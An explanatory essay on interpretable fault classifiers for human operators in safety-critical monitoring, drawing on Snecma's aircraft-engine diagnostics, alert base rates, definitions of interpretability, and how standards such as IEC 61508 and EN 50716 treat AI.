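# Interpretable classifiers for human operators in safety-critical monitoring

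## The monitoring operator and the problem of rare faults

An interpretable classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "healthy" and "faulty", by a method that a person can read and check. Engineers want such classifiers for safety-critical monitoring, where a wrong decision can wreck expensive equipment or kill people, and where a trained operator reviews the results and makes the final decision. Many accurate classifiers are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see how they get from input to output. Some industries won't accept black boxes for this work, so researchers have built models that operators can read.

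Aircraft engines are a well-documented example. In 2014 and 2015, Tsirizo Rabenoro and Jérôme Lacaille of the French engine manufacturer Snecma (now Safran Aircraft Engines) published several papers with Marie Cottrell and Fabrice Rossi of Université Paris 1 on a classifier for the operators who monitor the company's engines. Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2015) write in *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation* that they want to help the human operator rather than replace them, even if this makes the program less accurate. Jet engines hardly ever fail, which makes the operator's job harder.

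### From the sensor to the alert

The Rolls-Royce Trent 900, a large jet engine that powers the Airbus A380, has about 25 permanent sensors, according to *Engine Health Management* by Waters, the company's chief engineer for health monitoring. Many of them also serve the engine's controls and the cockpit displays. They measure shaft speeds, turbine gas temperature, the pressure and temperature between the main modules, and vibration. A magnetic detector in the oil system traps metal debris from worn bearings or gears.

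A computer on the aircraft takes a snapshot of these readings during take-off, climb and cruise. It also writes a short history of the key readings when something unusual happens, such as a turbine temperature above its limit, and a summary at the end of the flight. The aircraft sends these reports by radio or satellite while it is still in the air, over a text-message system called ACARS. A message holds only about 3 kilobytes, so for most flights the people on the ground get a handful of numbers, but they get them before the aircraft takes off again. In the 1970s, according to a presentation published by the PHM Society (2009), a flight engineer noted the readings by hand during cruise and the airline posted them to its engineering department, where somebody typed them in. Today Rolls-Royce's *The Power of Engine Health Monitoring* also advertises a more advanced service that works on continuous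 data.

Raw readings are hard to compare from one flight to the next because they change for reasons unrelated to the engine's health. The gas in the turbine, for example, is hotter on a hot day or when the pilot asks for more thrust. So for each reading, experts work out the value they would expect given the throttle position, the outside temperature and other recorded conditions, and subtract it from the measured value. The difference is the residual. If the correction is good, the residuals of a healthy engine vary around zero by about the same amount month after month. Statisticians call such a series stationary. When a fault develops, the residuals jump to a new average, scatter more widely, or drift steadily in one direction.

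The next step turns the residuals into an anomaly score, which grows as the engine's behaviour departs from what experts expect. One common method is to fit a bell curve to the residuals of healthy engines and score each new set of residuals by how improbable it is under that curve. When the score passes a limit, the system alerts the operator (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014, *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation*).

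*Placement of alert thresholds on abnormality scores*, a 2014 paper by Massé, Humeau and colleagues, engineers in the same industrial group, works through where to set the limit on an engine's daily oil consumption. If one day above the limit is enough for an alert, the limit has to be 0.31 litres an hour, which is higher than anything they observed on the healthy engine. If they require six days out of seven, they can lower it to 0.21 litres an hour. By their estimate, the six-day rule catches 97% of cases of moderate overconsumption, compared with 90% for the single-day rule, but it gives no alert for at least six days. The estimate is partly a guess, because the engineers had no data from engines that burned too much oil and shifted the healthy data upwards instead.

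### What the operator does with an alert

Each scoring program covers only the part of the engine that the expert who designed it specialises in, so the operator has to collect and combine the results. These may conflict or have very low confidence. Sometimes a fault appears only as a mismatch between two subsystems that each look normal.

The operator first confirms or dismisses the anomaly. If it is confirmed, they look for the probable cause, because the cause determines the repair, its cost and how long the aircraft stays on the ground. The result is a maintenance recommendation to the company that owns or flies the engine.

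Waters gives an example of this reasoning. Suppose an engine sucks in a small object that nicks a blade in the high-pressure compressor. The crew notices nothing, but over many flights the damage spreads until the airflow through the engine breaks down, which engineers call a surge. Before that happens, the damaged compressor loses efficiency, so the engine has to run hotter to produce the same thrust, and the corrected turbine temperature jumps from one flight to the next. Engineers can also calculate the compressor's efficiency directly from sensors in front of and behind it, which is a more sensitive measure than the turbine temperature. If the blade has lost metal, the rotor, which turns at about 12,000 revolutions a minute, is out of balance and vibrates differently. Each of these signs could have several explanations, but together they point to the compressor, so the engineers ask the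 airline to look inside with a borescope, a thin optical probe. They might want the inspection within two or three flights for a sudden change like this one, while several weeks may be soon enough for slow wear.

When Waters wrote, Rolls-Royce already used neural networks, the standard example of a black box, to detect such changes. An analyst in the operations centre confirmed each detection before the airline was told. The Snecma group, however, wrote that operators learn in training to understand indicators designed by experts and to reach complex decisions on their own, and that a new method must be at least partly explainable if operators are to accept it. Both companies wanted a person to make the final judgement, but they differed over how much of the preceding analysis that person needs to see.

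### The cost of being wrong

A missed fault can cause an in-flight shutdown, where the crew turns off an engine in the air, or an aborted take-off, a return to the airport, a delay or a cancellation. A false alarm can lead mechanics to inspect a healthy engine or, at worst, take it off the wing.

Most of these consequences are lost money and annoyed passengers. Waters says that monitoring exists mainly to cut maintenance costs and avoid disruption, and that it supplements separate, certified safety systems. Regulators do rely on it in one setting, however. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on routes far from any diversion airport to run an engine monitoring programme that detects deterioration early, and to investigate if their engines shut down in flight too often. The limits range from 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours to 0.02 for the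 most remote routes.

Actual engines do far better than that. The CFM56-7B, which powers the Boeing 737 and which Snecma built together with General Electric, had 0.002 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 flight hours in 2013, or one in 500,000 hours. It had 0.005 aborted take-offs per 1,000 departures, or one in 200,000, and a dispatch availability of 99.962%. (One earlier paper by the same group, Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for the Diagnostic of Aircraft Engine Based on Indicators Aggregation*, prints the shutdown rate as 0.02. This looks like a slip, because CFM International's *That's Not Something You See Every Day* (2004) had already put it at 0.002, and calculated that a 737 pilot would meet one shutdown every 165 years.)

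Early faults must be more common than these numbers suggest, since mechanics repair many of them before they can stop an engine. They are still rare, which causes two problems. The first is that engineers have very few examples for training a program to recognize faults. Scheduled maintenance tends to remove the early signs before anyone records them, and an expert has to go through the remaining data by hand. This is why the Snecma group tested its classifier on simulated signals. The second problem arises when the program is in use, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

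### The vocabulary of classification

A classifier assigns a class to each case it is given. The input is a list of features, which are measured or computed facts about the case, such as this week's average residual for turbine temperature or whether vibration has increased. Developers fit the classifier to training data, a collection of past cases whose correct class they know. They then try it on test data, which they kept out of training, because a classifier can do very well on cases it has in effect memorised and badly on new ones.

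Accuracy is the share of all test cases the classifier gets right. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases it flags. The base rate is the share of faulty cases among all the cases the classifier will be used on.

Accuracy is the best known of these measures and the least useful for rare faults. If one engine in 1,000 is faulty, a program that calls every engine healthy is 99.9% accurate but finds no faults. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more informative, but one can usually improve either rate only by accepting a worse value for the other. Lowering the limit on the anomaly score, for example, catches more faults but also flags more healthy engines. Engineers plot the two rates against each other as the limit changes to produce an ROC curve, which Simon (2010), in *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator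 Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric*, describes as a common metric for fault detectors.

An operator who sees an alert needs to know how likely the engine is to be faulty, which depends on the base rate of faults as well as on these two rates.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector catches 96% of faults and wrongly flags 30% of healthy engines. If it monitors 100,000 engines, of which one in 1,000 is faulty, it flags 96 of the 100 faulty engines and 29,970 of the 99,900 healthy ones. The operator receives 30,066 alerts, of which 96, or about 1 in 310, are genuine.

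If an operator spent half an hour on each alert, finding one fault would take about four weeks of full-time work. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every fault, only about one alert in 300 would be genuine. The false-alarm rate matters much more, so the table changes only that rate and keeps the 96% detection rate and the 100,000 engines.

| False-alarm rate | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
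|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96 | 29,970 | 0.3% (1 in 313) |
| 1% | 96 | 999 | 8.8% (1 in 11) |
| 0.1% | 96 | 100 | 49% (1 in 2) |
| 0.005% | 96 | 5 | 95% (19 in 20) |

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds excellent, and it still leaves the operator with ten false alerts for each real one.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Then:

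share of alerts that are genuine = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

This is easier to see in terms of odds. Before the alert, the odds that the engine is faulty are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by d/f, which for the first detector is 0.96/0.30, or 3.2. So the alert is only weak evidence of a fault, and the odds were very low to begin with. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the multiplier is 96.

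The 96% and 30% are close to the results of an early version of the Snecma classifier, which its designers later improved. About half of the signals in their simulated test data contained a fault, and roughly three in four alerts were genuine. At a base rate of one fault in 1,000 signals, the same program with the same two rates would give one genuine alert in 310. Readers of a fault detector's test results should therefore check what proportion of the test cases were faulty.

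Massé and colleagues start from what airlines will tolerate. Airlines want no more than 5% of alerts to be false, so that mechanics don't keep removing parts that turn out to be fine. The researchers assume that a given fault typically has a one-in-a-million chance of developing on a given flight or day. By Bayes' theorem, the false-alarm rate can then be at most about 5 in 100 million, which they note is orders of magnitude below what academic work usually aims for.

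No single reading is that reliable, which is why there are rules like six days out of seven. If a healthy engine exceeds the limit on 5.5% of flights, it will exceed it on at least seven flights out of nine in fewer than one in 20 million sets of nine flights. This calculation treats the flights as independent, which seems to me the weak point of the scheme.

If the correction for flight conditions is slightly off for one route or season, a healthy engine can exceed the limit nine times in a row.

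Recent tests on real flights show that detectors are still far from such numbers. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, collected 71,451 flights by Airbus and Boeing airliners and took the fault labels from maintenance logs. They studied the bleed-air system, which draws compressed air from the engine for use elsewhere in the aircraft. They counted the 100 flights before each fault as warning flights and set the detectors to catch only 10% of them, reasoning that this gives mechanics enough notice. They then measured what share of the alerts was genuine. The best classifier averaged 60% over nine fault scenarios, with more than 90% on two and less than 40% on three. The best detector trained only on normal flights averaged 23%. False alerts are a familiar problem for airline maintenance firms, and Aviation Week was still covering it in October 2026, in an article titled *False Alerts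 Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*.

When most alerts are false, an operator's work is mostly dismissing them, and the label "faulty" alone gives no grounds for dismissing one alert and pursuing the next. An operator who can see that an alert came from a jump in turbine temperature, while vibration and compressor efficiency haven't changed, has something to check.

Other monitoring jobs are similar. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how chemical plant operators monitor the process, handle alarms, diagnose problems and take action. Power-grid controllers and nurses who watch bedside monitors do much the same, also with many alarms and few real emergencies. These operators have far less time than engine operators, who can often take days over an alert. A plant operator with an overheating reactor may have minutes.

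## What makes a classifier a black box

A classifier can be a black box for at least three reasons. Its developer may keep it secret, it may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its inputs may mean nothing to the person who has to read them. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the weights of a huge neural network, for example, ends the secrecy but leaves the network just as hard to follow.

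### Secrecy, complexity and meaningless inputs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) counts a model as a black box if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, and its maker doesn't publish the formula. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the model if the company released it.

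Disclosure is the remedy for secrecy, but a company that sells predictions has a reason to keep its model secret. It also has a reason to make the model more complicated than necessary, because rivals can easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs.

Disclosure helps much less when a model is too complicated to follow. Outsiders can learn which variables it uses and study its parts, but they still can't trace a decision from start to finish. The developer can replace the model with a simpler one or add a post hoc explanation of its output, which a separate method generates afterwards. People have long disagreed about whether such explanations are good enough for safety-critical work.

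Meaningless inputs can make even a very simple public model hard to interpret. Suppose a program raises an alert whenever "component 7" exceeds 2.3, where component 7 is a mixture of forty sensor readings computed by a statistical procedure. Anyone can apply the rule, but an operator can't connect it to anything in the engine. The remedy is to build the inputs with people who know the engine. The Snecma group did this, and Rabenoro and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that none of its features is a black box. They also used yes-or-no indicators instead of p-values, because operators without enough statistical training might misread a p-value, which measures how surprising a change would be if nothing had really happened.

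*How the machine thinks*, an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, alongside secrecy and the scale of machine learning. Training can remedy technical illiteracy. The problem overlaps with that of meaningless inputs, since statisticians understand p-values and many operators do not, but training would not help anyone understand component 7.

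Secrecy can't matter much to Snecma's own operators, because the company writes its own classifiers. An airline that receives only the final recommendation may face all of these problems.

### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed three more precise properties.

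A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of the calculation for one case, which can be very different.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of tests. One test might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which a doctor would understand. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable.

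Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a weighted sum of features, researchers can prove that training will reach one best set of weights. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term instead to the procedure that turns an input into an output, which is a much easier test to pass. A program that copies the class of the most similar past case passes it, however many past cases there are.

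The first two properties matter most to an operator checking an alert, while algorithmic transparency is more useful to the engineer who retrains the model.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these terms and limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable, but it describes interpretability as ill-defined. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is also no standard way to measure these properties. That paper tested simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking what the formula does when one variable changes. A developer who claims that operators can follow a model could test the claim with the same kind of quiz.

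Lipton also accepts post hoc explanations as a kind of interpretability, and observes that human decisions are interpretable only in this way. An operator can give reasons for grounding an engine, but nobody can trace the process in the operator's brain, and the reasons may not match it.

Rudin instead distinguishes an interpretable model, which supplies its own explanation that is faithful to what it computes, from a post hoc explanation, which usually comes from a second model that imitates the first. Suppose a neural network flags an engine and a separate program reports that turbine temperature was the main reason. That report may or may not be right. If a small decision tree flags the engine after checking only for a jump in turbine temperature, the jump is the reason. But Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, use "interpretability"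 and "explainability" interchangeably, as they say most of the literature does.

Rudin doesn't think a single definition of an interpretable model is possible. An interpretable model is usually one whose developers have restricted its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the field. For instance, they might require that the estimated risk never falls when vibration rises. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) call a model fully interpretable if people can understand its whole calculation, and partially interpretable if they can understand only some of it, or only its predictions.

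*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) adds two requirements to simplicity. A model should stay roughly the same when the training data change slightly, and it should be almost as accurate as the best black box, because a much less accurate model has missed something in the data and will mislead its reader.

### Six hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge against particular models. The table assumes that a person needs ten seconds for each question or addition, the trees are balanced, and each small tree in the forest has eight leaves. A leaf is an end point of a tree, where the tree assigns a class.

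| Model | Steps for one decision | Time | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 5 leaves | 2 or 3 questions | 30 seconds | 4 questions |
| Tree with 10,000 leaves | 13 or 14 questions | Over 2 minutes | 9,999 questions |
| Weighted sum of 810 indicators | 810 additions | 2¼ hours | 810 weights |
| Forest of 500 small trees | 1,500 questions and a vote count | Over 4 hours | 3,500 questions |
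| Scoring sheet of 10 items, weights secret | 10 additions | Under 2 minutes, if the weights were known | 10 weights |
| Simple rule on a neural network's output | 1 comparison | 10 seconds | 1 limit, plus the network |

The five-leaf tree passes all of Lipton's tests if its questions are about things the operator recognises. But it may not be stable. Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error rate. An operator who learned the old tree would have to learn a new one after each retraining. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally good trees, because experts can choose the most readable one.

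A decision tree with 10,000 leaves is simulatable in one of Lipton's two senses but not the other. An operator can check any single alert in a couple of minutes, but nobody can read the whole tree and say how it will treat next month's engines. That may be acceptable to the operator but not to whoever has to approve the tree for use.

Rudin gives a similar example, a lender's model that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds. The lender can explain a rejection by showing the applicant only the condition that applied, but to explain an approval, it would have to show that every condition failed. An engine classifier of this type would need only a short explanation when it raised an alert but a very long one when it didn't, which is awkward when the operator suspects a missed fault.

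**The weighted sum of 810 indicators** is decomposable in principle, since each indicator has a meaning and each weight shows how strongly it counts. But nobody will add up 810 numbers for each engine. The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Lipton points out that the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Many of Snecma's 810 indicators are the same test with slightly different settings, so the weight of one would depend heavily on which near-copies are included.

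The forest of 500 small trees has the opposite problem to the large tree. A person can read one of its trees in a minute, but the forest decides by a vote of all 500, so no single tree explains the decision.

Explanations of forests are also hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) analyses the difficulty of computing several kinds, including a set of readings that guarantees the verdict whatever the other readings turn out to be. Under standard assumptions, no program can check such a set efficiently for every forest, even if all the trees are tiny. Checking becomes feasible when there are few trees, because the work grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations, while 500 trees with eight leaves each give a number 452 digits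 long. The paper recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

These are worst-case results, and solvers do better on some forests. With only 23 yes-or-no indicators, there are about 8.4 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

The secret scoring sheet is a black box only because its weights are hidden. If the program shows the total score and accepts any answers, an outsider can work out all ten weights in eleven attempts by answering "no" to every item and then "yes" to one item at a time.

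The definitions disagree about a simple rule applied to a neural network's output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable. Yet an operator can easily apply the rule "raise an alert if the network's score is above 0.7" without knowing what the score means, so the rule is simulatable but not decomposable. It is a counterexample unless the network counts as part of the model, in which case the model isn't simulatable.

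It seems right to count the network, but Snecma's indicators also come from calculations that operators don't do by hand. The difference is that an operator can look at a plot of the residuals to see whether the average really jumped, but can't check an unexplained score of 0.7 that way. A network that measured the length of a crack in a borescope image would be more like a sensor, since the operator could look at the image. Rudin and colleagues similarly think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify the output afterwards, as when a program outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.

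### The grey box and the disputed forest

Rabenoro and colleagues rule out pure black boxes and ask for at least a grey box, which they define as a model that logical or probabilistic reasoning can partly explain. They want the program to give a "proof of decision" with each decision it proposes. Their definition of a grey box is close to what Rudin and colleagues call partially interpretable. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much of the model must be explainable. Control engineers use "grey box" differently, for a model based partly on physics and partly on fitted data.

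A random forest takes a majority vote of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. In all three of their papers, the Snecma group say they will focus on interpretable classifiers and then choose the random forest. They concede that it is less interpretable than a single tree, but say it at least provides variable-importance scores, which measure how much the model relies on each indicator across a whole data set. Later in two of those papers, Rabenoro and colleagues call the forest's results very satisfactory, then say that operators would find the forest unacceptable because it works as a black box.

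This is partly because the forest served as a benchmark for how much information the indicators contain, but the papers do classify it both ways. Breiman, who developed random forests, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, and described tracing the vote of 100 trees as a Herculean task. He nevertheless argued that the goal should be accurate information rather than interpretability. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard and more readable method. The forest's importance scores also identified two variables, either of which alone provided almost all the predictive accuracy, while the logistic regression had identified two different ones.

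A forest can be a black box and still have useful importance scores. The scores help an engineer decide which indicators to keep, but they are the same for every engine, so an operator cannot use them to learn why the program flagged a particular engine today. Some methods do score the indicators for a single case, but they are post hoc explanations. Haddouchi and Berrado reviewed 59 papers that propose ways of interpreting forests, which suggests that many researchers do not consider forests interpretable on their own.

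The Snecma group's complaint also mixes two objections, that the forest has too many inputs and that an operator can't follow its vote. They say it would be unrealistic to ask an operator to review 810 values, but that is true of any classifier that uses all 810. The forest's accuracy levels off after about 25 to 30 indicators, so they could have run it on a list short enough to read. The operator would then understand every input but still have no way to follow the vote. Their definition leaves it unclear whether that would be a grey box. They preferred naive Bayes, which combines the indicators as if they were independent within each class and lets the operator see how likely each indicator is to be positive for each type of fault. They write that even this table of probabilities gives hints and does not "explain" the decisions.

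### The reader, the time and the number of items

Lipton admits that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human limits keep the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a full day's work is more than three orders of magnitude longer than a ten-second check.

Researchers have suggested various limits on the number of items. Rudin, citing psychological research, says people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. Bénard and colleagues cap their lists at 25 rules, a limit they call arbitrary, and consider the 30 to 50 rules of competing methods questionable. The Snecma group allowed at most 30 indicators to avoid overwhelming the operator, and ended up with 23 on one simulated data set and 11 on the other.

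These numbers are less inconsistent than they look, because an operator doesn't have to memorize a printed list. The 23 indicators also come from only three statistical tests, which check for a jump in the average, wider scatter and any change in the distribution. A trained operator can read the indicators in three groups, while someone unfamiliar with the tests has to interpret each one separately.

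An operator who spends ten seconds on each of 23 indicators needs just under four minutes to read them all. That is fast enough for an engine operator who has until the next day, but far too slow for a plant operator whose reactor is overheating. The same classifier can be interpretable in one control room and effectively a black box in another, so anyone who calls a model interpretable should say who will read it, how long they will have and how many items they will see.

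## What safety standards and laws say about opaque models

The Snecma group's demand for at least a grey box came from the company's own practice and the way its operators learn their job, not from a regulation. Other industries have written rules about opaque models, with varying force. A company that breaks a legal ban faces penalties or cannot sell its product. Engineers may depart from a recommendation in a technical standard if they can justify it. An industrial custom is a choice that companies have made and can change. People who write about safety software often call all of these bans, which makes the rules look stricter than they are.

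### Safety integrity levels

The most important standard here is IEC 61508, published in seven parts by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and computer-based systems that protect people, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one in 2010. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but manufacturers worldwide follow it, and several industries have based their own standards on it.

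Engineers start from the hazard. They estimate how often it would arise and how much harm it would do, decide how much risk is acceptable, and work out how reliable the protection has to be. The result is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. If the protection has to act less than once a year on average, engineers look at how often it fails when needed. If it acts more often or all the time, they count dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of university lecture notes, gives these ranges:

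| SIL | Fails when needed | Dangerous failures in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 to 100 times | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | Once in 100 to 1,000 times | One in 1 to 10 million hours |
| 3 | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 times | One in 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | Once in 10,000 to 100,000 times | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in the reactor once a year and the shutdown fails once in 200 attempts, which is in the SIL 2 range. The shutdown then fails to stop a dangerous buildup about once every 200 years.

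These failure rates don't cover every kind of failure, and software design mistakes are especially hard to quantify. A higher SIL therefore also requires developers to use stricter design and testing methods.

A fault detector that misses 4% of faults, roughly like the early Snecma classifier, would fall in the SIL 1 range even if its computer never broke down. The comparison is loose, since engineers normally calculate SIL figures from equipment failures, but it suggests that such a detector couldn't perform a SIL 2 function alone, however readable it was.

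The standard can apply to a classifier even when an operator makes the final decision. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) counts any decision-support tool whose errors could affect safety among the systems the standard covers. But Lundteigen points out that a SIL applies to a particular safety function, not to a whole plant. Sovrano and Masetti overlook this when they list AI tools that the standard rules out. They place health diagnosis for chemical plants at SIL 1 and 2, and railway fault detection at SIL 3, based on where the tools would work. A diagnostic tool that only helps people plan repairs may have no safety function, and therefore no SIL.

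### What the row on artificial intelligence covers

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for designing a program's overall structure. It grades each one at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or without a recommendation either way. In the draft by IEC (1997), row 5, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition has the same grades, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices.

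The title is much narrower than "artificial intelligence", since fault correction means that the system notices something wrong and works around it by itself. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, is surprisingly positive about it. IEC (2000) writes that AI can support forecasting faults from trends, correcting them, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way", because developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. It cites a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs built from rules that people write by hand, so the committee was evidently not thinking of models trained on data.

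A note in the same clause points to the "not recommended" grades and to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than correct it, because it can properly repair only a certain fraction of errors. This concern is sensible for a machine that repairs itself, but much less relevant to a classifier that sorts engines into healthy and faulty and leaves the rest to an operator, although the description does mention forecasting and maintenance.

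In practice, engineers read the row as covering all AI. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and Sovrano and Masetti write that it practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. This broad reading covers naive Bayes as well as a neural network with a billion weights, because both learn from data and the row makes no exception for models that people can read. The narrow reading also treats readable and opaque models alike, because it does not cover advisory classifiers of either kind.

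### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended must explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor, an independent person or body that judges whether the system is safe enough. The developer must also justify leaving out a highly recommended technique.

The same standard rates the programming language C according to the precautions taken with it. IEC's table of languages lists plain C as not recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but lists C as highly recommended at every level if programmers keep to a restricted part of the language, follow a coding standard and use tools that check the code without running it. The committee had identified what made C dangerous and which precautions dealt with it. Table A.2 has no second row for AI with suitable precautions, such as a trained model small enough to read and to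 test on every possible input.

Persuading an assessor is harder than it sounds. Manufacturers usually hire an outside company such as TÜV or Exida to certify their products, and the assessor needs an accepted way to judge a trained model. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) treats the verification and validation of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems as an open question. If nobody knows how to argue against a recommendation not to use such models, it works much like a ban. Unlike a ban, though, it lets a developer with a good argument go to an assessor without waiting for the standard to change.

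Other industries have followed IEC 61508. Sovrano and Masetti find the standards for the process industry and machinery just as strict. They interpret IEC 60880, the nuclear standard, and DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, as barring AI from the most critical functions. The car industry's ISO 26262 does not mention AI. Sovrano and Masetti interpret the omission as permitting its use, while the engineer at Analog Devices thinks IEC 61508 should in theory apply instead.

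### The reasons, and whether readable models meet them

The 2010 edition links the grades to properties that a safety program should have and that AI makes harder to achieve. Sovrano and Masetti list five of these properties, and Lundteigen explains four of them. The right-hand column of the table shows how they apply to a naive Bayes classifier with 23 yes-or-no indicators, about the size that the Snecma group arrived at.

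| Property | Difficulty with a trained model | Naive Bayes with 23 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness against the specification | Training data take the place of an explicit specification | Same difficulty |
| Freedom from design faults | Reviewers can't check the trained function as they would check ordinary code | They can read every probability, but not tell by reading whether it is right |
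| Simplicity and understandability | The function is neither transparent nor easy to explain | Much easier |
| Predictable behaviour | Performance may decline over time, and the training data may have gaps | A computer can list the output for all 8.4 million inputs, but the engines may still change |
| Design that people can verify and test | Testers can't tell how much of the model they have covered | They can cover all of it, but need real faults to know the correct answers |

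A readable model therefore removes some of the grounds for the grade, but it does not improve the quality of the data. If the simulated faults used to train the classifier are unlike real ones, its table of probabilities will be wrong even though it is easy to read.

Engineers once had a similar argument about software itself. Until the 1980s, according to Lundteigen, safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software seemed opaque and could hide a fault for years, whereas relays seemed transparent and easy to check. Industry spent the 1990s agreeing on safe ways to use the controllers, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508. This precedent suggests that better methods can overcome such objections, but the methods took years to develop and rely on people being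 able to specify and review what a program does.

### The railway standard and its 2026 draft

European railways have their own software standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128. Its table of design techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so it cannot be read as narrowly as IEC 61508. The table makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and is restrictive at SIL 1 and above.

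In April 2026 the committee responsible for the standard released a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, for comment until 26 June. The committee decided against "less restrictive provisions" because there are no accepted ways yet to verify AI in critical railway systems, and limited the draft to guidance and clarification. The most useful clarification is that the table applies to software that runs as part of the railway system, not to tools that help people develop it. A programmer may use AI to draft test cases or look for errors in code, though the committee wants a record of which version of the tool and model produced each output. The draft could still change, and the committee does not expect to publish the amendment before April 2027.

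The draft also gives four difficulties with machine learning that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

- The training data must contain enough cases to make an unforeseen situation sufficiently unlikely.
- Nobody can see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so testers can't know how much of it they have covered, and they can't make up for this by inspecting the code.
- Developers want the model to generalise to cases they never defined, which makes it hard to show that it learned the right function.
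- A model may respond to statistical patterns that are not causes, and an attacker may be able to fool it with small changes to the input.

The committee attributes the difficulty with visible structure to machine learning in general. Deep neural networks do have this difficulty, but a small decision tree or a table of 23 probabilities for each class does not, because anybody can print it out and inspect it. The other three difficulties apply to readable models too, although an expert who reads the table may notice a pattern that makes no physical sense. The committee could reasonably keep its restriction on readable models because of those three difficulties, but it has not made that case separately.

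Railway companies also have more legal reason to follow their standard than most users of IEC 61508. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, prepared the amendment at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Sovrano and Masetti note that IEC 61508 does not have that status.

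### Sorting AI by how well engineers can check it

The IEC and its sister body ISO have been working on an alternative to a single grade for all AI, beginning with *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/IEC TR 5469. As a technical report, it offers advice but contains no requirements. Its introduction contrasts two situations. In the first, scientists understand how a system's inputs relate to its behaviour, and engineers can build a transparent and reasonably complete model whose safety they can demonstrate. In the second, no scientific model exists, the trained model may be neither transparent nor complete, and its safety is hard to demonstrate.

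The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to give the necessary assurance, and engineers can identify them. For class III, they can't identify such methods. The class depends on the state of the evidence, not on whether the program learned from data. Classifying by evidence is better for somebody who wants to use a readable model.

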